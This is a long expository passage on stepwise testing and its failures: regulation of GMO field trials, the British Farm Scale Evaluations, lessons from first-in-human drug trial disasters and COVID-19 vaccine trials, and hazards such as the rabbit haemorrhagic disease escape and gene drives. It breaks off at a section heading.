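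On 24 April 1987 a company scientist in a protective suit sprayed modified bacteria on a small plot of strawberries in Brentwood, California. Intruders had uprooted most of the plants the night before, and staff had replanted them. Five days later, Lindow's group planted treated potatoes near the Oregon border. These were the first authorised outdoor releases of modified bacteria, although a company in Wisconsin had planted modified tobacco in 1986. Monitors found few of the bacteria beyond the plots.

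That was reassuring about short-term spread, but some critics worried that replacing ice-forming bacteria over a whole region might affect the weather. These bacteria also drift into clouds, where they may help rain and snow to form. A trial on a strawberry patch was too small to test for such an effect.

### From the greenhouse to small fields

In June 1986 the White House published a policy on biotechnology that relied on existing laws and divided oversight among the agencies. Its research guidance recommended moving stepwise from the laboratory to the growth chamber and greenhouse, then to limited field tests and finally to large ones. The German lawyers von Kries and Winter, in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (2011), point out that this was general advice and that no individual permit depended on following it.

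By 1989 American agencies had permitted more than 50 releases, all of which they considered low-risk. The National Research Council's *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989) proposed that reviewers of later releases ask whether the organism and the site were familiar enough to judge the risk, whether the organism could be confined, and what would probably happen if it lasted longer or spread further than intended. If the organism was familiar and similar ones had proved safe, testing could follow established practice. Otherwise reviewers would have to rely on the answers to the other two questions.

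Plants did better than microbes on all three counts. Breeders had tested hundreds of millions of plant types outdoors, and they knew how to keep plants apart, remove flowers and destroy a failed plot, whereas nobody can retrieve bacteria from the soil. The National Research Council also expected whole classes of organism to become familiar enough to need very little oversight, but its panel warned that a familiar organism is not necessarily safe.

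The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, gave small field trials their own rules in *Safety Considerations for Biotechnology* (1992). These "Good Developmental Principles" applied to the second of three stages, after laboratory and greenhouse work and before larger field trials and commercial production. The OECD reasoned that researchers can watch an organism more closely in a small trial and contain it more easily if something goes wrong. A "small" trial was one no larger than needed to answer the research question.

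The OECD advised researchers to use as few modified organisms as practicable, limit their spread, monitor for them inside and outside the site, and have a plan for ending the trial. Researchers could justify a plant trial by ensuring that the plants would not reproduce, for instance by using sterile ones, or by showing that the plants were unlikely to survive beyond the site and that any new toxin was unlikely to harm wildlife. Microbes were harder to assess because some of a large population may persist and pass genes to other species, so the OECD recommended thinking about them in terms of probabilities.

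In its principles, the OECD also accepted that people who already had enough experience and knowledge might not need to go through every stage.

### Step by step in law

In the preamble to their 2001 directive, the European Parliament and Council note that living organisms, whether released in large or small amounts, may reproduce and cross national frontiers, and that the effects may be irreversible. This reason for caution would not apply to a pill. Recitals 24 and 25 of the preamble contain the step-by-step principle and the requirement for field testing before sale.

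Recitals explain a law but do not impose duties on their own. According to von Kries and Winter, an authority therefore cannot refuse a permit simply because an applicant has broken the step-by-step principle. But it can use the principle to interpret the binding articles, which require a risk assessment and official consent before any release. Austria made stepwise release a binding condition in its own law.

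China made staged testing compulsory for genetically modified farm organisms in 2001. A developer must first run a small test under controlled conditions, then a medium-sized one in natural conditions with safety measures, and then a large one before commercial production. The developer must report the results of earlier stages when applying for permission to start the next.

| Place | Main steps | Legal force, as von Kries and Winter describe it |
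|---|---|---|
| United States | Laboratory, greenhouse, limited field test, large field test | Guidance for research |
| European Union | Less containment and larger releases, if earlier results allow it | A principle for interpreting binding rules |
| China | Restricted, enlarged and productive testing | Compulsory stages |
| Brazil | None laid down | None |

China's rule is the clearest, but not necessarily the strictest. Von Kries and Winter found its standard for granting consent vague compared with the European one, and a law that requires three stages of approval can still leave officials free to grant all three.

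### When nobody tested for the harm

von Kries and Winter also looked at applications for permits in Europe and found a weakness in how the steps were connected. Applicants could ask to skip a test on the ground that nobody had noticed any adverse effect at an earlier step. The two lawyers argued that this proves nothing unless somebody had tested for that effect.

Suppose a seed company grows an insect-resistant maize on ten plots for three years and measures only the yield. It can truthfully report that it noticed no harm to butterflies, but it would have reported the same thing if half of them had died, because it never counted them. More plots would not help, because the rule of three works only for a harm that someone would have noticed.

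No one was required to do the counting early enough, either. Authorities could order tests to control the risks of the current trial and demand missing information when the company applied for the next step. But von Kries and Winter found no power in European or national law to require a test at one step solely to inform the next, and the monitoring duties did not fill this gap.

A company might run the tests anyway, since the authority must refuse permission for the next step if it finds a gap in the data. But the company may discover the gap only after the growing season, when the plants are gone. It then has a strong reason to argue that the risk is negligible, and the authority has to either impose another year's delay or guess. Von Kries and Winter suggested official guidance on which tests belong to which step, which seems modest and sensible. Such guidance would not catch a harm that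 nobody had thought of. For those harms, the directive relies on general surveillance after release. Von Kries and Winter were willing to treat surveillance as an additional step, but not as a reason to postpone tests that a company could have run before release.

### The British Farm Scale Evaluations

The British government had paid for tests of a specific harm a decade earlier. In the late 1990s, companies wanted to sell beet, maize and oilseed rape that tolerated powerful weedkillers. Earlier reviews had concentrated on the plants themselves, such as whether they would spread or were safe to eat. The government's wildlife advisers were more worried about the spraying. Farmers would be able to treat a growing crop with a chemical that killed every other plant in the field, including weeds that feed insects and produce seeds for birds.

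The industry agreed to postpone commercial growing while ecologists ran the Farm Scale Evaluations. Between 2000 and 2002, farmers sowed about 60 fields each of beet, maize and spring oilseed rape. A similar number of winter rape fields followed slightly later. The researchers divided each field in two and chose at random which half would get the modified variety. The farmer managed the other half as usual. The researchers counted weeds, seeds and insects in both halves. They had calculated that about 60 fields per crop would probably be enough to detect a 50% difference.

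In 2003, Matthew Heard and colleagues published the weed results for the spring crops. In beet and spring rape, the modified halves ended the season with between a sixth and a third as much weed growth and fallen weed seed as the conventional halves. The store of weed seeds in the soil was about 20% lower afterwards. The modified beet also had fewer bees and butterflies, and the modified rape had fewer butterflies.

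Maize gave the opposite result, with 82% more weed growth late in the season on the modified halves and 87% more weed seed falling there. Many farmers had treated the conventional halves with atrazine, a persistent weedkiller that is very effective in maize, so more weeds survived under the new system. The European Union was about to withdraw atrazine, and critics said this made the comparison obsolete. A reanalysis in 2004 found that the advantage of the modified maize would probably shrink without atrazine but not disappear.

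The differences came from which chemical farmers sprayed and when, not from any direct harm the added genes did to weeds or insects. A beet bred by ordinary methods to tolerate the same weedkiller would presumably have had the same effect. The researchers needed real farmers working at the scale of a field to detect this effect, because breeders kept their small plots free of weeds.

Even testing the crop in sixty fields could not show how it would affect the countryside as a whole, because that depends on how many farmers adopt it. If modified beet cuts the weed seed in a field to a third, growing it in 10% of beet fields reduces the total across all beet fields by about 7%, and growing it in 90% reduces it by 60%. Birds might make up for a 7% loss by feeding elsewhere, but that would be much harder if nearly every beet field had changed.

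In 2004 the government opposed growing the beet and the spring rape in the way the farmers had tested, and accepted the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

### Gene-edited plants and the 2026 rules

Older methods of genetic modification usually added genes from unrelated species. Newer ones can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA, or insert DNA from a plant it could have been crossed with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants altered by these techniques count as GMOs, so developers had to meet the full requirements of the 2001 directive.

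The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides plants made with these techniques into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that nature or conventional breeding could also have produced. A plant in this category may have no more than 20 changes per copy of its genome, so barley, which has two copies, could have 40, and bread wheat, which has six, could have 120. Ordinary edits may each replace or insert at most 20 DNA letters but may delete any number. No more than three of these edits may fall within a sequence that codes for a protein. Separate limits apply to DNA inserted from related plants.

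For category 1 plants, GMO law no longer requires an outdoor trial, a review of the results or later monitoring of the individual plant. Instead, the developer asks a national authority to confirm that the plant meets the criteria, which takes about eleven weeks if nobody objects. The European Parliament and Council describe this check as technical and state that it involves no risk assessment. It takes place before any field trial, on the reasoning that the trial's results could not affect the answer. The same confirmation covers both testing and sale, and ordinary crosses of the plant need no new one.

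Category 1 plants still come under the laws for conventional seeds and food. Breeders of the main farm crops must enter a new variety in official growing trials before they can sell it. Those trials mainly check that the variety is distinct, uniform and worth growing, so passing them is little evidence that it is safe for wildlife. Authorities also keep their emergency powers to restrict unsafe food or seed.

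All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and consent before a field trial, and again before sale. But the authority can waive monitoring after sale if earlier releases and the risk assessment justify it, and can ask for less data about simpler changes. After its first renewal, permission normally lasts indefinitely.

Supporters can reasonably answer that the law has never required conventional breeders to release plants in supervised stages, even though some use radiation or chemicals to cause thousands of random mutations. If two plants have the same DNA, it makes little sense to test one for years and exempt the other. The National Research Council argued in 1989 that reviewers should judge the organism and the place where it would be released, not the method used to modify it.

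By that argument, though, the number of changes to a plant's DNA is also a poor guide to risk. One deletion can change when a plant flowers or let it survive a frost that would have killed it, while 40 others may do nothing. The legislators partly accepted this point and excluded from category 1 any plant intended to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance, however small the genetic change. They acknowledge that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can cause problems whatever the breeding method. The Farm Scale Evaluations support the exclusion, but they also give no reason to exempt herbicide-tolerant crops produced by ordinary breeding.

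The new rules are in force but do not yet apply. According to the European Commission, they took effect on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, after it has adopted further rules on what developers must submit. Until then, a company that wants to plant a gene-edited crop in the EU still needs a risk assessment and consent. The UK has already moved away from this. Testbiotech (2026), a German institute critical of genetic engineering, notes that field trials of such plants there no longer need formal approval. (The change covers England.)

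Two lawsuits could still change or overturn the regulation. Slovakia has challenged it before the EU's Court of Justice, and a German association of organic plant breeders and others have brought a separate case before the lower court, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (September 2026), published by the campaign site GMWatch. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement by an Austrian association of producers of GMO-free food, welcomes Slovakia's challenge as a chance to settle open questions of liability. It also objects that most products of the new techniques will reach shoppers without a label. The labelling requirement for category 1 plants covers seed but not food, which would make it harder to trace an unexpected illness to a particular plant.

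## Making the first human trials safer, 1993–2026

Drug trials have had legally defined phases since 1963. American regulations gave a rough number of people for phase 1, but did not fix how long investigators should wait between the first volunteer and the second, or how long they should watch someone after the last dose. Three trials went badly wrong over questions like these. The COVID-19 vaccine trials later went largely as planned, but missed a harm too rare for them to detect.

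### Fialuridine: harm that came after two months

In 1993 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave fialuridine, a drug against the hepatitis B virus, to 15 outpatients who were due to take it for six months. For eight weeks the side effects were mild and the amount of virus in the patients' blood fell steeply. Then the side effects worsened, and the investigators lowered the dose for some patients and stopped it for three. In late June one of those three, 17 days after stopping, went into hospital with a failing liver. The investigators told all the patients still taking the drug to stop immediately, but six more patients became severely ill over the next few weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

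The group was large enough to reveal the danger. A harm that strikes seven people in 15 would show up in a test on ten people more than 99% of the time. But the earlier trials, which the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) describes, had treated people for much shorter periods:

| Trial | Patients | Length of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fiacitabine, which the body turns into fialuridine | 12 | About 4 weeks |
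| Fialuridine, first trial | 43 | 14 days, with a second course for four patients |
| Fialuridine, second trial | 24 | 28 days |
| Fialuridine, 1993 NIH trial | 15 | 6 months planned |

The investigators had kept the second fialuridine trial to 28 days because they had few animal results for longer treatment. They then went straight to a six-month trial, more than six times as long. The drug company Eli Lilly started a 90-day trial at about the same time, but only five patients had received the drug when that trial ended. If the company had finished the 90-day trial first and followed the patients for a few months afterwards, it would probably have discovered the damage. Some of those patients would have been injured, but nobody would yet have taken the drug for longer than 90 days.

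In one clear earlier case, a 59-year-old man died four months after finishing the 28-day course, with the same acid build-up in the blood, inflamed pancreas and fatty liver that the 1993 patients developed. He had also had his gall bladder removed after the course, which made the cause of death harder to identify. The investigators discussed his case at length with the FDA and others before going ahead with the 1993 trial. They did not blame the drug, but they remembered him, which probably explains why they ended the trial so quickly.

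The usual sign of liver damage was also misleading. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, but in hepatitis B a temporary rise in these enzymes can mean that the patient is clearing the virus, so the investigators took such rises as good news. An FDA task force later argued for a worst-case analysis, which would attribute to the drug every large enzyme rise, and every liver or pancreas problem within six months of the last dose. By that standard, 24 of the 79 patients in the three earlier trials had shown possible liver damage.

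The Institute of Medicine rejected this approach. It pointed out that enzyme levels had changed very little in the patients who died, so a stopping rule based on them would have relied on the wrong sign. It also warned that most drugs for serious diseases would fail a test that attributed every decline in a patient's health to the drug. James Jurin had used much the same worst-case rule for smallpox inoculation in 1723, but he could compare the result with deaths from natural smallpox. The FDA's method would have been much more useful if the fialuridine trials had included an untreated group to show how many such patients would have fallen ill anyway.

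Reviewers disagreed about blame. An NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", while the FDA warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and trial rules, according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The animal studies had shown no sign of the illness, so nobody could have predicted it from them. Peltz, Glenn and colleagues later reproduced it in mice with human liver cells, in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*. They cite evidence that the drug enters the energy-producing parts of human cells more easily than those of ordinary mice. But the trial's planners could have chosen a smaller jump than the one from 28 days to six months.

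### TGN1412: six men in an hour

In the TGN1412 trial on 13 March 2006, harm appeared within about an hour, but that was too late to protect anyone in the group. TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody, a laboratory-made protein designed to attach to one target in the body. Its target is on most T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune system, and the antibody activated those cells. In rodents, it had mainly stimulated the T cells that calm the immune system.

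The German company TeGenero hired Parexel, a firm that runs trials, to test the antibody TGN1412 on 32 healthy volunteers in London. The plan divided them into four groups of eight, with doses of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In each group, six people would get the antibody and two a placebo. The investigators would observe each group for 14 days, and a safety board would have to approve the next dose. The plan included nothing to slow the testing within a group.

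From 8 a.m., the staff began a new infusion every ten minutes. The six men who received the antibody had theirs at 8:00, 8:20, 8:30, 8:40, 8:50 and 9:00. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men afterwards, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. Even if the first man's headache began after only 50 minutes, it started at 8:50, when the fifth man was due to receive his dose.

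Within 90 minutes all six had a violent inflammatory reaction called a cytokine storm. Their immune systems were releasing huge amounts of cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to one another. After 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

British regulators found that the antibody was not contaminated or badly made and that the staff had followed the approved plan. The fault was in the plan, although it had anticipated a cytokine storm. TeGenero had told the ethics committee that the risk was low but could not be ruled out, and had promised to monitor cytokines closely. The staff took blood samples as planned, but an outside laboratory analysed them, so the doctors had no results as the men got worse.

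### The proper interval

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommends a "proper interval" between one volunteer and the next, long enough for problems to emerge. Investigators should justify its length in the trial plan. The interval should last at least until the drug reaches its highest level in the blood or has its greatest effect. At the start of a trial, the report suggests a longer wait, until the level has fallen again and the volunteer is still well. The plan should also say when laboratory results will arrive, because a blood test can protect the next volunteer only if someone has seen the result.

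In London, a two-hour wait after the first man received the antibody would probably have been enough to spare the other five. By then he would have had a severe headache, back pain and perhaps violent shivering.

Waiting between doses makes a trial longer. Suppose six people are to get the drug and six a placebo, with a day between doses. If the investigators treat all twelve one at a time in random order, they need 11 intervals. If they treat them in pairs, with one person on the drug and one on placebo, they need only five and still never give the drug to two people at once. However, staff or volunteers may find it a little easier to guess who got what, because there are only 64 possible orders for the pairs, compared with 924 for the twelve individuals.

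The Royal Statistical Society also concluded that the London design "was not suited for testing safety", although safety was its stated main purpose. A placebo group is useful for judging tolerability, meaning milder complaints such as headaches and nausea, because people also get these on a placebo. It adds little when the harm is sudden organ failure. In London all six men on the antibody fell ill and both men on placebo stayed well. If the illness had been unrelated to the antibody, the chance that the two men who stayed well would be the two on placebo was one in 28, or 3.6%, since there are 28 ways to choose two people out of eight. That is fairly modest evidence by the usual standards of statistics. Yet nobody doubted that the antibody had caused the illness, because healthy men do not collapse after an infusion of salt water. For the same reason, giving the antibody to one man would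 have provided nearly as much information as giving it to six.

After the disaster, experts reassured the public that first trials in humans rarely caused serious harm, but the record they had in mind came mostly from conventional chemical drugs. British regulators reviewed their approvals since May 2004 and found 40 first trials of monoclonal antibodies. Even if none of the 40 had caused a serious injury, the risk could still have been as high as about 7.5% per trial, by the rule of three.

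### The Duff report

The British government asked Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to lead an expert inquiry. Its final report in December 2006 made 22 recommendations for first human trials of higher-risk drugs. One was to treat volunteers one after another, with time for observation in between. The inquiry also recommended that regulators consult independent specialists and that investigators consider whether healthy people should take part.

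Duff's group also recommended changing how developers chose the starting dose. Developers had usually worked down from the highest dose that did animals no visible harm. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) notes that monkeys had received 500 times the London dose of TGN1412 without a cytokine storm. The group suggested starting instead from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, using evidence from human cells as well as animals. It also wanted companies and regulators to share unpublished results, so that companies could learn from each other's failures. A solicitor for some of the volunteers called the report a whitewash because it did not say exactly what had gone wrong.

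In 2007 the European Medicines Agency published its first guideline on such trials. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412*, a medical review, says that European regulators adopted Duff's recommendations. Some members of the Royal Statistical Society's working party thought the regulators had adopted them only in part. Bird, Bailey and colleagues, in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, complain that consultation had weakened the part about waiting between volunteers.

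### BIA 10-2474: a gate that did not close

In 2015 Biotrial, a French company, began testing BIA 10-2474 in Rennes for the Portuguese drug maker BIAL. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's natural cannabis-like substances. Investigators first gave successive groups single doses that rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. They then gave other groups a daily dose for ten days, raising it with each new group.

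The fifth of these repeated-dose groups received 50 mg a day. On 10 January 2016, the fifth day, one man developed blurred vision and a severe headache, and he was in hospital by the evening. At about eight the next morning, the staff gave the other volunteers their sixth dose. Later that morning the man fell into a coma, and he died on 17 January. Over the next two days, four of the five others on the drug developed symptoms and went into hospital, and the last followed as a precaution.

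These volunteers were healthy, so they had no underlying disease that could explain the symptoms, as the fialuridine patients did. The investigators also had a whole night between the first hospital admission and the next dose, which the investigators in London did not, but nobody acted on the symptoms in time.

The trial plan made this easier. Its stopping rules, which it described only as guidelines, dealt with raising the dose for the next group. They called for a halt if at least four people in a group had the same kind of severe reaction, or if at least six had abnormal laboratory results, heart traces or vital signs. Only six people in each group received the drug. A possible warning had also appeared in the 10 mg group, where two volunteers each had trouble with their vision twice, but the companies' safety committee decided that the drug was not responsible.

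Bird and colleagues also question the choice of 50 mg, which was not in the approved plan. According to a French expert committee, 5 mg was enough to block the enzyme completely, so higher doses could do little more than act on something else in the body. The committee strongly suspected that such an unintended effect caused the injuries.

Repeated doses can also build up. If the body removes half of the drug each day, a daily dose of 50 mg accumulates towards 100 mg, the highest single dose already tested, because each new dose is added to half of the previous day's total. If removing half takes two days, the total rises towards about 170 mg, more than any volunteer had experienced. The expert committee reported that the drug stayed in the body for a long time, and longer at higher doses. But the investigators started the 50 mg group only 18 days after the 20 mg group finished, too soon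 to take that group's blood levels into account.

The programme also had one fewer regulatory review than a traditional one. French regulators approved the single-dose and repeated-dose trials in one plan, so the companies reviewed the results of the first themselves. If BIAL had applied for the trials separately, it would have had to show regulators those results before starting the second. Combined plans had become common by then, as the European Medicines Agency's *Proposals to revise guidance on first-in-human clinical trials* (2016) explains, and the agency accepted them as long as each decision used the results so far.

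### The European rules of 2017

In the Rennes trial, only the first group, on the lowest dose, began with a sentinel pair, one person on the drug and one on placebo. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017, and the new version took effect in February 2018. The agency now expects sentinel dosing in every group, for repeated doses as well as single ones, unless the company gives a scientific reason not to use it.

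Several of the other rules respond directly to what happened in Rennes:

- The plan must set a maximum exposure, a limit on how much the dose can rise between groups, and criteria for choosing any dose not fixed in advance.
- Healthy volunteers should generally not receive more than the amount needed for the drug's intended effect, and investigators should not look for the highest dose they can tolerate.
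- The levels that build up with repeated doses should normally be no higher than those already tested with single doses.
- The plan must have stopping rules for the individual, the rest of the group, the next dose, the next part of the trial and the trial as a whole, though the same criteria can serve for several of these.

The agency's minimum stopping rule, one serious reaction or two severe ones in a group, is far more sensitive than the thresholds used in the Rennes trial. The table gives the chance that each threshold would be reached in a group of six, if the volunteers react independently.

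| Share of people the dose harms | 1 reaction (agency, serious) | 2 reactions (agency, severe) | 4 reactions (Rennes, severe) | 6 reactions (Rennes, abnormal test results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 34% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 98% | 89% | 34% | 2% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 90% | 26% |

The Rennes rule would have failed to stop a dose that caused severe reactions in half of all people about two times in three. Under the 2017 rules, the first man's admission to hospital would have stopped the sixth dose if somebody had accepted that the drug might be responsible. The doctor who sent him to hospital raised that possibility.

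Sentinel dosing alone would have helped less. It works best for a harm like the one in London, which struck everybody within hours. If a drug harms one person in five, a single sentinel will miss the harm 80% of the time. If a sentinel in Rennes had started one day ahead of the group and fallen ill on the fifth day, the others would already have taken four doses. Commenting on a draft of the guideline, Bird and colleagues thought that treating one pair 24 hours ahead would often be too little, and suggested several pairs, each a day or more apart. They also wanted safety committees to have independent members. The agency let companies set the length of the wait based on how the drug behaves and how much is uncertain. This is reasonable because drugs differ so much, but it depends on companies being honest about what they do not know.

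Disasters of this kind are rare. The agency had counted about 14,700 phase 1 trials in the European Union since 2005, with 305,000 participants, according to RAPS (2016), a society for regulatory specialists. About 3,100 of the trials were the first in humans, and two of these had severe incidents, Rennes and one other, or about one in 1,550. Phase 1 trials worldwide had 12 reported deaths over 50 years, five of them possibly caused by the drug, according to a talk by Jan de Hoon in *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*. He put the risk at about one death in 500,000 participants. Such averages are a poor guide to the risk of an unusually novel drug, which is why companies should match their precautions to the uncertainty under the guideline.

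### Overlapping the phases for COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 vaccine developers were under more pressure to hurry than Jonas Salk had been. They saved time mainly by starting each phase before finishing the previous one, and by manufacturing millions of doses before knowing whether the vaccine worked. If a vaccine failed, the manufacturer or government that had paid for the doses would lose the money, but no volunteer would be worse off.

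Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases of their vaccine trial in one plan. The American part began in May 2020 with groups of 15, of whom 12 received a vaccine and three a placebo. Researchers observed the first five people to receive a new candidate or dose for several hours, and the rest of the group had to wait until the next day for their injections. The companies tried two candidate vaccines at several doses, in younger adults before older ones. When the highest dose of one candidate caused too much fever and pain, they did not give that group a second injection. In late July they chose one candidate and dose and began the large trial, while still following the volunteers from the first groups.

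About 43,000 people took part in the large trial, half of them on placebo. By November there had been 162 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The FDA would not consider an emergency authorisation until at least half the participants had been followed for two months after their last dose, because most known reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. So the developers kept the checks between stages but made the reviews faster. When vaccination of the public began in December, nobody could have been observed for much more than seven months, so, as with fialuridine, the trials would have missed a harm that took a year to appear.

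Developers could also pause a trial when a volunteer fell ill. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer in Britain developed inflammation of the spinal cord, and resumed them after independent reviewers examined the case. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial in October because of an unexplained illness, which later proved important.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a conventional vaccine trial, investigators have to wait for people to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers, so a few dozen people can be enough. The first challenge trial for COVID-19 began in London in March 2021, with 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29 who had not had the disease or been vaccinated.

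The doctors put a very small dose of virus in each person's nose and isolated everyone for at least two weeks. They started with a few people at a time. For the first ten volunteers, they planned to give an antiviral drug as soon as tests detected an infection. An independent board reviewed the results, and the doctors then gave the virus to the others without that precaution. Eighteen people became infected. None became seriously ill, although most had a disturbed sense of smell, which took months to recover in a few cases.

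Eighteen infections without serious illness could not establish that the trial was safe, because by the rule of three the risk of serious illness could still have been as high as about 17%. The doctors relied mainly on what was known about the very large number of young adults who had caught the virus naturally. Using young, healthy volunteers also limited what the doctors could learn, because such people were the least likely to die of COVID-19. The trial started too late to speed up the first vaccines, and served mostly to find a suitable dose and to show how an infection develops. In a later study in Oxford, investigators raised the dose up to 10,000-fold in people who had already had COVID-19, and still found it difficult to give them a lasting infection.

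### Clots too rare for the trials

In March 2021 doctors in several European countries reported unusual blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's vaccine. The patients also had very few platelets, which was strange because platelets are cell fragments that help blood to clot. In April American officials found the same syndrome after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used similar technology. They paused its use after six cases among nearly seven million doses.

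The clots usually began within a month of vaccination, so the trials had lasted long enough. They were simply too small:

| Vaccine | People vaccinated in the main trials before approval | Later estimate of the clotting rate | Chance of no case among that many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | About 12,000 | About 15 per million first doses (Britain) | 84% |
| Johnson & Johnson | About 22,000 | About 3 per million doses (United States) | 93% |

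To have a 95% chance of seeing one case, AstraZeneca would have had to vaccinate about 200,000 people and Johnson & Johnson more than 900,000. One case would not have been enough to identify the syndrome. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial in October 2020 because a 25-year-old man who had received the vaccine developed a clot in the brain. Investigators found no clear cause, and the trial resumed. Tests did not show that he had the antibodies typical of the new syndrome until after the reports from the public. His case, like that of the man who died after 28 days of fialuridine, could be recognised as a warning only once there were similar cases.

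Post-release monitoring found the clots but at first underestimated how common they were. By the end of March 2021, British regulators knew of 79 cases after about 20 million doses, or 4 per million. The later figure was nearly four times as high, partly because doctors had learned what to look for and partly because younger people, who were at greater risk, had started getting vaccinated.

The regulators then had to decide what to do about a vaccine that was saving many lives. Statisticians at Cambridge compared the serious clots that AstraZeneca's vaccine would cause with the intensive care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks when little virus was circulating. For every 100,000 people in their sixties, it would prevent about 14 admissions and cause 0.2 cases of serious clotting. For people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 cases. Britain therefore offered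 adults under 30 a different vaccine, and soon extended this to everyone under 40. Narrowing the group was better than continuing to give the vaccine to all adults or stopping it altogether, but it was possible only because there were other vaccines to offer.

### Less testing on animals

The most important recent change is to the testing done before human trials. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would phase out its requirement for animal tests of monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs, and rely more on computer models and lab-grown human cells. In December it proposed letting developers of many antibodies skip long studies in monkeys.

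TGN1412 is a good argument for this change. Monkeys had tolerated the antibody, but British scientists later found that, once fixed to a plastic surface, it made human white blood cells release cytokines. Laboratory tests on human cells might still have missed the danger of fialuridine, since cells in a dish may not survive for the two months that the damage took to appear. They can also miss an effect that involves several organs at once. If these tests replace animal studies before anyone knows how often they miss a danger, the first volunteers will carry more of the risk, and investigators will have more reason to start with a very low dose and a long wait.

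## Hazards that a small trial cannot contain

When a volunteer in a drug trial falls ill, investigators can stop giving the drug, which limits the danger to the people who have already taken it. In 1995, a virus that Australian scientists were testing on rabbits escaped from the test pens, and they could no longer contain it by stopping the trial.

### The escape from Wardang Island

European rabbits are a severe pest in Australia, and scientists there wanted to control them with rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, a calicivirus that kills most infected rabbits within 24 to 60 hours. They spent several years in a high-security laboratory checking that it infected only European rabbits, then moved the tests to quarantine pens on Wardang Island, 4 km off the coast of South Australia. They relaxed containment one step at a time, much as the European directive on modified organisms would later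 recommend.

Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, reconstruct what happened next. On 23 September 1995 the virus spread from one pen to another, and a day later it probably infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area. It reached the mainland around 1 October, but nobody found a dead rabbit there until 12 October. By about that date the virus may already have been at two sites more than 300 km from the island.

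Flies had probably carried the virus. Later experiments showed that it can survive in a fly for up to nine days, and that the specks a fly leaves on grass contain enough of it to infect a rabbit. Blowflies could cross the sea much more easily than rabbits could. The authorities had a plan for an escape, called Operation Garter, but it failed to contain the virus (Effler 2015, *Australia's War against Rabbits*).

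Rabbit numbers fell by 60% nationally, and by more in dry areas. The escape therefore had roughly the effect that an authorised release would have had, and Australia used the virus officially from 1996. This outcome was lucky, because if the laboratory tests had missed a danger to some native animal, the island stage would have done almost nothing to limit the damage.

New Zealand's government refused to approve the virus in 1997. A farmer allegedly smuggled it in from Australia anyway, and other farmers reportedly used kitchen blenders to prepare more of it from dead rabbits. When a hazard can multiply, one person can deliberately spread it despite an official decision against its release.

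### How a gene drive spreads

The rabbit virus passed between animals, as smallpox had passed from inoculated patients to their servants, but a gene drive passes from parents to offspring. Animals have two copies of most chromosomes and give each offspring one, so an altered gene on one copy normally reaches half of the offspring. A gene drive raises that share. In the best-studied kind, biologists insert the genes for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the altered one. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, and almost all the offspring inherit it.

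Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria in two ways. *Suppression* reduces the number of mosquitoes, for example by making females with two copies of the drive infertile. *Alteration* leaves the mosquitoes alive but makes them less able to carry the parasite.

The simplest model assumes that copying always works, that the drive does carriers no harm, and that animals mate at random. Let q be the share of chromosomes without the drive. A share q² of the offspring receive two such chromosomes. Every other offspring has the drive and will pass it to all of its own young. The only source of drive-free chromosomes in the next generation is therefore the q² that never received it, so q becomes q². After n generations the share without the drive is

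q^(2ⁿ)

If the drive starts on 1% of chromosomes, q is 0.99:

| Generation | Share of chromosomes with the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 10 | 99.997% |

Releasing a hundredth as many animals delays a gene drive's spread by less than seven generations, because the drive roughly doubles in frequency each generation while it is rare. If a mosquito generation takes a month, the smaller release gives the testers about half a year more. In effect, the trial doubles in size each generation without anyone reviewing the results in between.

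### How few animals are enough

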